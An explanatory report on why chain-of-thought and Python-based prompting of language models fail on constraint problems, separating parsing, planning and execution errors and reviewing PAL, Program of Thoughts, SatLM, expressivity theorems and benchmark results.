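# Planning errors and execution errors: why step-by-step and Python-based prompting fail on constraint problems

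## Three steps of solving a problem and the errors of each

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to continue text one fragment at a time. People now give them problems that take many steps, such as word problems, timetables, logic puzzles and proofs. A model makes a planning error when it chooses steps that cannot lead to the answer even if it carries them out correctly. It makes an execution error when it chooses steps that would have worked but makes a mistake in one of them, such as adding wrongly or losing track of a value.

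The difference has practical weight, because a remedy for one can do nothing for the other. A calculator or a programming language will carry out a step reliably, and it will carry out a useless step just as reliably. Work on the distinction grew out of three styles of prompting, that is, of wording the text that a user gives the model. One small problem is enough to compare them. Two numbers add up to 20, and the first is 4 more than the second. What are they? (The answer is 12 and 8.)

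### Three styles of prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write its reasoning in steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced it as a change to few-shot prompting, in which the prompt opens with a handful of solved examples for the model to imitate. Ordinary examples pair a question with its answer. Wei and colleagues put a short worked solution between the two. They wrote eight such examples by hand and reused them on four of their five sets of math word problems. For the two numbers, the output might read:

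> Call the second number s. The first is s + 4. Their sum is 2s + 4 = 20, so 2s = 16 and s = 8. The first number is 12.

The model generates all of this, from the reading of the question to the division by two. The content of the steps matters. When Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots as long as the required equation, accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Later users often dropped the examples and just asked the model to think step by step. Reasoning models need even less prompting because developers train them, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that are correct), to write long reasoning before they answer.

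Program-aided prompting gets the model to write a program, usually in Python, whose output is the answer. Two groups proposed it in the same month: Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. For the two numbers a model might write:

```python
total = 20
difference = 4
second_number = (total - difference) / 2
first_number = second_number + difference
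print(first_number, second_number)
```

Here the model writes Python code, and an interpreter, the software that runs the code, calculates 16 and 8. Chen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time would get fifty additions in a row right less than 1% of the time.

Gao and colleagues built their prompts from existing chain-of-thought examples where they could, rewriting the steps as lines of code. Some prompts kept the English sentences as comments, which Python skips. They also deleted the final answers from the examples, since the model no longer has to produce one. They gave variables names that describe their role, such as `num_apples_in_basket`. The choice of names doesn't affect how Python runs the code, but the model does worse without meaningful ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced the names with a, b and c, the share of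 problems solved in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. It fell to 45.8% when they asked for one final equation instead of several lines. They also tried a prompt with an instruction but no examples. Models then tended to reason in English inside the comments, so Chen and colleagues made the comment sign slightly less probable.

Programs like the one above are imperative: they state how to reach the answer, as steps in order. A declarative text states what must be true of the answer and leaves the method to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SATLM*, built a prompting method on this idea, with a solver named Z3. In their notation the two-number problem becomes:

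```
first = Variable()
second = Variable()
first + second = 20
first = second + 4
solve(second)
```

The equals signs between the unknowns express equations, whereas in Python they would assign values. Python would reject the third line. Ye and colleagues chose a notation close to Python because models are trained on so much Python, and a small script converts the output into Z3's input format. They kept the descriptive names and English comments, and wrote their examples for the same questions as the other two styles.

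Their prompts illustrate the contrast. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave Denny some, and has 12 left. The program-aided example computes `denny_lollipops = jason_lollipops_initial - jason_lollipops_after`. The declarative one records `jason_lollipops_after = jason_lollipops_initial - lollipops_given`, which follows the order of the story and leaves the number given away as an unknown. In another problem, six pairs of shoes and four jerseys cost $560, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. The program has to divide 560 by 6 + 4 × ¼ straight away, so its writer must do the algebra first. The declarative version has one line for the bill and one for the price ratio.

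### Parsing, planning and execution

Ye and colleagues describe all three styles with one scheme. Parsing turns the wording of a problem into its facts, constraints and question. Planning chooses which steps to take, and in what order, to get from the parsed problem to an answer. Execution carries out the chosen steps, which may be arithmetic, single deductions or updates to a record of the state. In symbols, parsing yields a pair (Φ, Q), where Φ is the set of conditions and Q the quantity in question. Planning yields a list of steps r₁, …, rₙ, and execution runs them and returns the result of the last. The styles differ in who does what:

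| Style of prompting | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | model | model | model |
| Program-aided (PAL, Program of Thoughts) | model | model | Python interpreter |
| Declarative with a solver (SatLM) | model | solver | solver |

The solver must find a value a for which ∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a) holds, meaning that Q equals a whenever the values of the unknowns V satisfy the conditions Φ. For the two numbers, Φ is the pair of equations, Q is `second`, and a is 8. Z3 is sound, meaning that any values it returns satisfy the conditions, so the answer must be right if the parsing was. This approach raised accuracy on most of the benchmarks Ye and colleagues tried.

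Each step can fail in its own way. A parsing error occurs when the model misreads, leaves out or wrongly writes down a fact or constraint of the problem. For example, it might misread which number is 4 larger and write second = first + 4. Correct algebra would then give 8 and 12 in the wrong order, and Python or Z3 would give the same result from the same misreading.

For an example of a planning error, suppose the model correctly identifies a total of 20 and a difference of 4, but its whole plan for finding the second number is second = 20 − 4. Subtracting 4 from the total gives twice the second number, so the plan is missing a step that halves the result to get 8. Python runs the line as written and prints 16, with no error message because the code is valid.

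In an execution error, the model sets up the problem correctly but miscalculates. For example, it reaches 2 × second = 16 and concludes that the second number is 9. A Python interpreter would have prevented this error.

Published examples are not always easy to classify. Gao and colleagues open their paper with a faulty chain of thought about a bakery that baked 200 loaves, sold 93 and then 39, and got 6 back unsold from a grocery store. The model computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The right answer is 74, because the returned loaves should be added back. But the arithmetic is correct, and Python would print 62 for the same expression. The paper uses this example to argue for having an interpreter do the computing, yet the example contains no execution error. The model chose the wrong operation or perhaps misunderstood "returned", and an interpreter alone could not have fixed either mistake.

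Algebra errors are also hard to classify. In one problem that Ye and colleagues reprint, the model has to isolate an unknown number of french fries and fails to flip the sign of one term. They count this as a planning error because the model makes it while arranging symbols into a chain of calculations, before any calculating starts. It could also be called an execution error, if the plan was to isolate the unknown and the model carried it out incorrectly. Both readings are defensible, so a count of planning errors depends on the labelling rule. Execution errors don't always involve numbers either. In family-relation puzzles, Ye and colleagues count a misapplied kinship rule as an execution error, as when a model infers that the father of Helen's daughter is Helen's son.

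With Python in charge of the computing, the errors that remain should lie in parsing and planning. Chen and colleagues looked at 198 failures of their method on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the model had put wrong values into its variables, which is a kind of parsing error. In 33% it had the right values and the wrong computation, and in another 15% both had gone wrong. (The rest they judged to be correct answers after all.)

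A solver doesn't correct parsing errors either, but it exposes some of them. If the conditions contradict each other, Z3 reports that no solution exists. If the model has left out a condition, several solutions may fit, and the system can flag the problem as ambiguous. In one case from Ye and colleagues, three numbers sum to 500, but the model never wrote down the 500. Other misreadings go undetected, including the swapped condition in the two-number problem. In another problem, a small bell rings 4 times more than a third as often as a big one. The model multiplied by 4 instead of adding 4, and the solver returned a definite but wrong answer.

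The same weakness occurs in industrial-style optimization, where the task is to find the cheapest or shortest arrangement that the constraints allow. A survey, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), lists missing or incorrect constraints first among formulation errors. A correct final answer is weak evidence that the model parsed the problem correctly, because the survey reports that a model can reach the best possible value with only half of the constraints written down when the missing ones happen not to affect the optimum.

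### A puzzle with no order of steps

The two-number problem is a small constraint problem, which means that solving it requires finding values for several unknowns that satisfy every stated condition at once. School algebra has a standard method for solving it, but many constraint problems have no such method. One example involves four people, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and a row of four seats, numbered 1 to 4 from the left.

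- Ana sits next to Ben.
- Dev sits somewhere to the left of Ben.
- Cleo sits next to neither Ana nor Dev.

Four people can sit in 24 different orders, and only one meets all the conditions. The conditions relate people's positions to one another without fixing anyone's seat, so we have to search by making an assumption, working out what follows, and checking for contradictions. If Ana takes seat 1, Ben must take seat 2, which is a contradiction because Dev must sit to Ben's left and Ana has the only seat there. Backtracking means dropping an assumption that led to a contradiction and trying another, so we next try Ana in seat 2. Ben can now take seat 1 or seat 3. Seat 1 leaves no seat for Dev on Ben's left, so Ben takes seat 3, Dev seat 1 and Cleo seat 4, and every condition holds. To show that no other order works, we must also try Ana in seats 3 and 4, and both fail.

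Starting with Cleo would have been faster. Her only possible neighbour is Ben, so she must sit at an end of the row with Ben beside her. If she sits at the left end, Dev has no possible seat. So Cleo takes seat 4, Ben 3, Ana 2 and Dev 1, after a single dead end. Starting with Cleo is a planning decision, but the wording of the problem gives no reason to do so. Her condition is listed last, but it could have been listed first. Reordering the conditions of a constraint problem doesn't change the problem, so their order carries no information about the order in which to use them.

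A typical word problem is different because its story already contains the plan. In an example from Gao and colleagues, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. A program that follows the sentences in order prints the answer, 8. Ye and colleagues argue for declarative prompting on the grounds that chains of thought and programs work well when the wording lays out the reasoning, but less well when it only lists premises and constraints.

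The hardest example Ye and colleagues give comes from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A doctor must prescribe exactly five of nine treatments under rules such as "if W, then not F". To show that the doctor must prescribe U after choosing O, the worked solution assumes that U is left out. The other rules then require both W and F, which breaks the rule against combining them. Ye and colleagues ran no program-aided prompts on the LSAT because they saw no way to represent such a proof by contradiction in that format.

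That is a limit of the format more than of Python. A few lines of Python can test all 24 seatings, and Chen and colleagues' prompts include a small search like this, a loop that tests five answer options for divisibility by 9 and 12. But this only helps if the model writes a search, and most of the example programs it imitates run straight from top to bottom.

A Python program can also be partly declarative, as some of Chen and colleagues' examples for algebra questions show. These write down equations and pass them to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. One concerns a boat that travels at 11 km/h with the stream and 5 km/h against it. This is again a problem of two unknowns with a known sum and difference, but here the library does the algebra that the model would otherwise have to plan. The styles differ in whether the model's text lays out the steps or only the conditions.

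The declarative text for the seating puzzle is easy to write: each person's seat is a whole number from 1 to 4, no two are equal, Ana's and Ben's differ by 1, Dev's is smaller than Ben's, and Cleo's differs by more than 1 from both Ana's and Dev's. The solver makes assumptions and backtracks, so the model does not have to find a good starting point, such as Cleo.

### Other meanings of "plan"

From here on, "plan" means the ordered reasoning steps that lead from a parsed problem to its answer, as it does for Ye and colleagues. Researchers use the word in at least three other ways, so results that seem to conflict are sometimes about different things.

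*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) defines planning as extracting a problem's variables into a formal specification and stating how they relate. Execution is whatever turns that specification into an answer. For math problems, the plan is a Python program, so it covers both parsing the problem and planning the steps. For logic problems, the plan is a set of logical formulas, which is the output of parsing alone, and choosing the order of deductions counts as execution. The paper's finding that chain of thought helps mainly with execution is therefore not evidence that models choose their steps well on logic problems.

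Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning much as this report does, as deciding what steps to take and in what order. In their experiments, though, the model is given the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn the model gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Since the words given at each turn are the plan, any mistake the model makes is an execution error.

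In automated planning, an old branch of artificial intelligence, the answer is a plan, which is a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into one that meets the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of getting a package to London by truck, where the plan is to load the package, drive and unload it. A model may reason well or badly while finding a plan. The best language models can now plan in this sense, although several well-known earlier papers concluded that language models "cannot plan". Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks, while the strongest conventional planning program solved 234.

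Even within automated planning, the word "planning" may cover more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions about actions and goals to open language models of up to 27 billion parameters, and analysed the answers with statistical methods from educational testing. The answers best fitted a statistical model with two separate abilities, in which strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first, judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, judging which states are reachable at all and which conditions every route to the goal must pass through, hardly improved. The first ability is close to what this report calls execution, and the second is closer to search. The match is loose because Huang and colleagues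 were studying a different kind of planning.

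## Theory: why a fixed order of steps fails when search is needed

Execution errors build up with the number of steps in a solution, and planning errors build up with the number of choices. Basic probability shows why a tool can remove all execution errors and leave planning errors unchanged.

### Two formulas for failure

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the answer, t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ, as in the earlier example of fifty additions. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. They call this the horizon length:

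> H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 0.5, a model with p = 0.99 gets through about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 gets through about 693. When p is close to 1, this horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so reducing the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times longer. Requiring a 90% chance of success shortens the horizon to about 10 steps for the model with p = 0.99.

Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for this calculation. Their measurements, covered in a later section, show that step accuracy falls during a long task, so the formula is too optimistic in that respect. It is also too pessimistic because models catch some of their own mistakes.

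Now suppose execution is perfect, but the solution contains five points where the model must choose between two options. The options look alike, only one at each point leads to the answer, and the model can't go back and change a choice. It then succeeds with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If both kinds of error occur, the chance of success is pᵗ/32. Running the calculations in Python sets p to 1, but the chance of success is then still only 1 in 32.

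This model is also a simplification. Options seldom look exactly alike, as Cleo's condition in the seating puzzle showed. If a language model picks the right option 90% of the time, it gets through five choices with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Those odds might improve with better training, but not with more accurate arithmetic. They would also be higher for a puzzle with several solutions.

The model fails mainly because it cannot go back. A model that recognises dead ends and goes back will always find the answer eventually. It may have to try all 32 routes if dead ends show up only after all five choices, but it makes at most five wrong turns if every wrong choice leads to a contradiction at once. Even starting again with random choices helps, if something can reliably check the final answer. With 22 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right passes 50%.

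### A puzzle that needs an assumption

Four unknowns, x, y, z and w, are each either true or false. They must satisfy five conditions, which logicians call clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or z
4. not z or w
5. not w or not y

"Or" here allows both options to be true. A clause with two options settles a value only when one of them is known to be false. At the start no values are known, so no single clause settles one. Forward deduction, which draws new conclusions from known facts, therefore cannot start, and we have to assume a value.

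We first assume that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, but clause 2 makes y false. This is a contradiction, so we drop the assumption and set x to true. Clause 3 then makes z true, clause 4 makes w true, and clause 5 makes y false. All five clauses hold, and this is the only solution because the clauses forced every value.

A model that commits to its first guess might write this instead:

> Let x be false. By clause 1, y is true. By clause 5, w is false. By clause 4, z is false. The answer is x false, y true, z false, w false.

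Each deduction is valid, and every clause holds except clause 2 of the five. The error is in the plan rather than the execution, because the chain treated an assumption as a fact and had no step for testing it. A model that reaches clause 2 can still wrongly declare the puzzle unsolvable, when the contradiction rules out only the assumption.

The same plan in Python fails in the same way:

```python
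x = False      # first guess
y = not x      # clause 1
w = not y      # clause 5
z = w          # clause 4
print(x, y, z, w)
```

Python prints `False True False False` and no error message. If we change the first line to `x = True`, the rest of the script prints the correct answer, so the whole failure comes from one guess that the script never revisits. A loop over all 16 combinations needs no guess:

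```python
from itertools import product
for x, y, z, w in product([False, True], repeat=4):
    if ((x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or z)
            and (not z or w) and (not w or not y)):
        print(x, y, z, w)
```

It finds the solution on the twelfth combination. The condition inside the loop just copies the clauses, and their order doesn't affect the result, so this program is nearly declarative. The later comparison of Python with solvers covers how often models write such searches.

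Looping over every combination quickly becomes slow. Each extra unknown doubles the number of combinations, so 30 unknowns have more than a billion. Backtracking is usually faster because one contradiction can rule out many combinations. In the example, the contradiction from "x is false" rules out eight of the 16.

The example shows what it takes to retract an assumption, but it isn't a hard problem. A solver can avoid the assumption by combining clauses 1 and 2, which require x to be true whether y is true or false. Puzzles whose clauses have at most two options also have a fast method, however large they get. The solver assumes a value and follows its consequences to the end. If no contradiction appears, the assumption can stay for good, because every clause it affected is now satisfied. With three options per clause, this guarantee no longer holds. Making one option false leaves two open,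 and a contradiction may not appear until many choices later.

### What a chain of thought can compute

A written chain of reasoning can also drop an assumption, as when the model writes that x must be true after all and continues from there. So a model could in principle carry out a long search in text, and several theorems show that the design of language models permits this.

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token (a word or fragment of a word). This limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence when it answers immediately. When it writes a chain of thought first, each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later operations can build on earlier ones. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as increasing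 the model's effective depth in proportion to the chain's length.

They proved the benefit for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. For any limit on input length, a transformer with five layers and a width that doesn't depend on the limit can write out a correct solution to every arithmetic problem within it. Four layers are enough for the equations. If a transformer of fixed depth has to answer immediately, its size must grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. This negative result assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed conjecture about which problems very shallow circuits can solve.

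Feng and colleagues extended the positive result to dynamic programming, a method that breaks a problem into subproblems and solves each from the stored answers to earlier ones. One example is finding the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of letters that turn one string into another. The theorem requires the number of subproblems to grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such problems have an order of steps that works for every input, so a model can learn the plan once and then only has to execute it. Nobody knows a fixed order that solves constraint problems in general in polynomially many steps.

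Small experiments matched the theory. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on worked solutions to the two mathematical tasks and two dynamic programming tasks, and the models solved all four almost perfectly. Models trained to give the answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain matters for problems of any kind. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that such a machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer can solve after writing t tokens, then for inputs of length n, ignoring logarithmic factors,

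> TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine using one token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same place, and looks up what it wrote there. This construction also shows that a chain of thought can revise what it wrote earlier. The old text remains, but the transformer uses the newest entry, just as a later "x is true" replaces "let x be false".

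In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that a chain of about log n tokens keeps a transformer within TC⁰, the same class as with no chain. A chain of about n tokens lets it imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and keeps track of a fixed number of states. With chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. P includes puzzles made up of facts, prohibitions and rules such as "if a and b, then c", where forward deduction is always enough. It also includes puzzles like the five-clause example, whose clauses have two options each.

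*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem about circuits. With a chain of T tokens, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T logic gates, even if it calculates with only a constant number of bits, provided that T is polynomial in the input length. A circuit that tests all 16 combinations in the example is small, so a fairly short chain could test them too.

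These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also makes a small change to the usual architecture and uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such worst-case results with the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

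### What NP-completeness adds

The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives Sudoku as an example, since a solution can take painstaking work to find but seconds to check. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP. 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses with three options each, is NP-complete.

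Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no such method exists. AI systems have recently settled several related questions, but P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture. After those proofs, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

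If P ≠ NP, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal analysed can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with a chain of thought of polynomial length, because chains of that length let these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. This limit would hold for any weights, so training could not remove it.

If P ≠ NP, every other algorithm, including the Python loop and Z3, must also take more than polynomial time on some puzzles. The case for handing a puzzle to a solver therefore rests on its speed and built-in search. The amount of search varies greatly from puzzle to puzzle, and we measure it in a later section by the number of conflicts Z3 runs into.

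The Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer supports the argument that the hardest puzzles require exponentially long chains. It conjectured that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. If that were true, Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound would imply chains of exponential length. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI independently produced a similar result. Neither result settles P versus NP, because a running time with such an exponent can still outgrow every polynomial, as 2 to the power √n does.

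No one has also shown that the new algorithms speed up real puzzles. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. Basu and Sabin similarly note that a proof that P = NP need not come with a method fast enough to use.

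Worst-case theorems describe how the work grows as puzzles get larger, so they can't explain why a model fails on a particular small one. A model could write out and test all 24 orders of the seating puzzle in a few hundred short lines. If it still gives a wrong answer, the cause must be what it learned to do or a limit on how much it could write.

### Whether training teaches models to look ahead

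*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) offers one account of how learning might go wrong. It distinguishes two processes that critics of language models often confuse. When a model generates text, it predicts each token from the ones it has already written, including any mistakes. In ordinary training, it predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing.

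The common objection that errors compound during generation is the same argument as the pᵗ formula. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept it but regard compounding errors as a failure to execute a plan. The model may still have learned a good plan, and an added procedure for checking and backtracking might recover it. Their own concern is that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the plan in the first place.

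To show this, they designed a deliberately easy task. It uses what they call a path-star graph, in which several paths lead away from a central start node and never meet again. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start and a goal, which is the end of one of the paths. The answer is the list of nodes from start to goal. Suppose node 7 is the start and the two paths are 7, 12, 40, 3 and 7, 58, 9, 21. If the goal is 21, the answer is 7, 58, 9, 21.

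The only hard step is choosing between 12 and 58. To do this, the model has to follow each path to its end or, more simply, trace the one path back from 21. After 58, it only has to look up each next connection.

Teacher forcing lets the model learn a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. When the model has to predict 9 in training, it can already see 58 in the correct answer, so it can find the connection that starts at 58 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse whose apparent arithmetic depended on its coach's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the one straight after the start, so once the model has mastered it, only predicting that node still trains it to look ahead.

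That node provides a weak training signal, because the model must trace the whole path back from the goal to predict it. One wrong operation makes the final guess useless, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If each of l operations could be any of C candidates, there are Cˡ possible combinations, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five operations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove an exponential lower bound on learning time under assumptions that formalise this all-or-nothing situation.

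The experiments used three models: a small transformer trained from scratch, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each was trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape and tested on new graphs of the same shape. All three learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs with d paths, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as choosing a path at random at the start: 50% for two paths and 20% for five.

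They then put a random neighbour of the start node into the answer and let the model continue. The model followed the path from that neighbour correctly nearly every time, except on graphs with many paths, where training was difficult. So these models executed almost perfectly, but they guessed the first step, which was the only one that required planning.

Two changes to the training support the explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the models started at the goal and worked back, and even models trained from scratch then learned the task. The networks could represent the easy solution, but hadn't found it when the answer ran forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the visible part of the correct answer with meaningless placeholders, which rules out the cheat. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most of the others the models couldn't even fit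 the training data.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the models had to commit to a first node without writing anything beforehand. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that this node depends on an unwritten chain of thought, the path in reverse. A model that wrote the reversed path first would need only lookups. Reasoning models can do this. When reinforcement learning rewards them for correct final answers, they continue from their own text and have no correct solution to copy from, so the Clever Hans cheat doesn't carry over directly to that part of their training.

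It could still affect what models learn from solutions written by people. A published solution to a logic puzzle tends to leave out the dead ends. It opens with "Cleo must sit at one end" and continues with simple deductions, each of which a model can learn to predict from the line before. The author doesn't explain why they began with Cleo. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture something similar for fiction, where an author has to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict appears first on the page. They expect a model trained on novels to learn the easy continuations first, and then to invent conflicts at random and force a resolution onto them.

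## Experiments that change who plans and who computes

Unlike theorems about what a language model could compute, experiments can identify the step that went wrong when a real model fails a problem. One such experiment keeps the model and the problems the same, has a program carry out one step without mistakes, and measures how much accuracy rises. If Python takes over the arithmetic and accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, then arithmetic errors alone caused about a quarter of the original failures (10 out of every 40).

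This calculation misses some errors. Suppose a model fails 35 out of 100 problems: 20 only because of a wrong sum, 10 only because of a wrong plan, and 5 because of both. Python fixes 20 of them, although 25 contained a wrong sum. A new tool can also affect steps it doesn't replace. With Python, the model writes code instead of sentences, and it may plan better or worse in code. The rise in accuracy is therefore a net figure, since the model may now fail some problems it used to solve.

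### Python does the arithmetic

The main experiments in the PAL, Program of Thoughts and SatLM papers all used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex for writing code, so their figures are easy to compare. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gao and colleagues measured 65.6% for chain of thought and 72.0% for PAL. Chen and colleagues, using their own prompts, measured 63.1% for chain of thought and 71.6% for Program of Thoughts. By the calculation above, wrong arithmetic alone accounts for 19% of the chain-of-thought failures in the first paper and 23% in the second.

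The arithmetic in those problems is very easy, and about half the numbers are integers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a second version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. Chen and colleagues' programs reached 61.8% on the same questions. On GSM-Hard, Python removes half of chain-of-thought failures, although the stories, and so the plans they require, haven't changed.

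Gao and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning on 25 questions with and without the large number. In 16 of them the wording was nearly identical, so the error must have been in the calculation. In the other nine, the large number seems to have changed the reasoning too. PAL's 11-point drop also suggests that large numbers affect the reasoning, because Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. Perhaps a story with an absurd quantity is harder to turn into a program.

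To test whether part of Python's gain comes from writing code rather than from running it, Gao and colleagues had the model write the same kind of program and then state the result itself. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K, hardly more than the 19.7% it solved with no steps. Code without an interpreter is far worse than a chain of thought, even though the model does the computing in both. This is probably because a line such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` names a quantity without giving its value. The model then has to work out every value at once when it writes the answer, whereas a chain of thought records each result for the next step to use.

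Chen and colleagues tried a smaller change, a calculator that recomputes the equations in a written chain of thought. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, about a quarter of the gain from programs. They attribute the small gain to a rigid procedure that missed many of the calculations. The figures also fit another explanation: writing code might lead the model to better plans, in which case the interpreter accounts for only part of the gain from programs.

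Voting can also remove arithmetic errors. In a method called self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times with some randomness, and the most common answer is chosen. With 40 attempts per question, the gap Chen and colleagues measured between programs and chain of thought on GSM8K shrank from 8.5 points to 2.0. Arithmetic errors seldom repeat exactly from one attempt to the next, so the wrong totals vary while the correct ones match. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, voting didn't close the gap, and chain of thought reached 44.4% while programs reached 68.1%. FinQA's numbers often run into the millions, and voting can't help if the model almost never gets the right total.

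Python also helped with parts of execution other than arithmetic. Gao and colleagues gave the model lists of household objects and asked how many were, for example, vegetables or musical instruments; PAL raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.7%. On questions about the colours and positions of objects in a row, it raised accuracy from 86.3% to 95.1%. Chain of thought did worse on longer rows, while PAL stayed close to 100%. The program is little more than a list and a loop, so nearly all the difficulty lies in keeping track of the objects. These gains depend on a model that can write code. With text-davinci-001, an older model that programs poorly, PAL did worse than chain of thought on GSM8K.

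The interpreter was still useful when models first improved. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4, and having it write programs raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA. On GSM8K that removed 65% of the failures, a much larger share than with Codex, because GPT-4 made few mistakes that the interpreter couldn't fix.

### One kind of plan, three ways to run it

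In 2024 Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution more explicitly by comparing five settings. In one the model answered directly, and in another it wrote a chain of thought. In the other three it first wrote a plan, then either answered directly, worked through the plan in words, or passed it to a tool. Their "plan", which includes parsing the problem, is a Python program for math, run in Python, and a set of formulas for logic, solved by Z3.

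They ran the settings on four models. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, gave these accuracies in percent:

| Setting | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
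| Plan, then tool | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

(ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems in ordinary sentences.)

On GSM8K, running the model's programs in Python gave the right answer about nine times in ten. When the model had to answer immediately after writing a program, it was right only about four times in ten. The model wrote new programs in each setting and the prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a 51-point gap is far too large for those differences to explain. The model had good plans but couldn't execute them without writing down the intermediate results. When it could write them down, its accuracy rose to 92.0%.

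Python improved Codex's results on GSM8K in 2022, but by 2024 plain chain of thought did slightly better for three of the four models tested. The exception was Mistral 7B, the weakest. Some programs didn't run at all, and a model that works in words can correct a faulty plan partway through, which an interpreter never does. GSM8K's arithmetic is easy, however, and on GSM-Hard Python still beat chain of thought for all four models, by 18 to 26 points.

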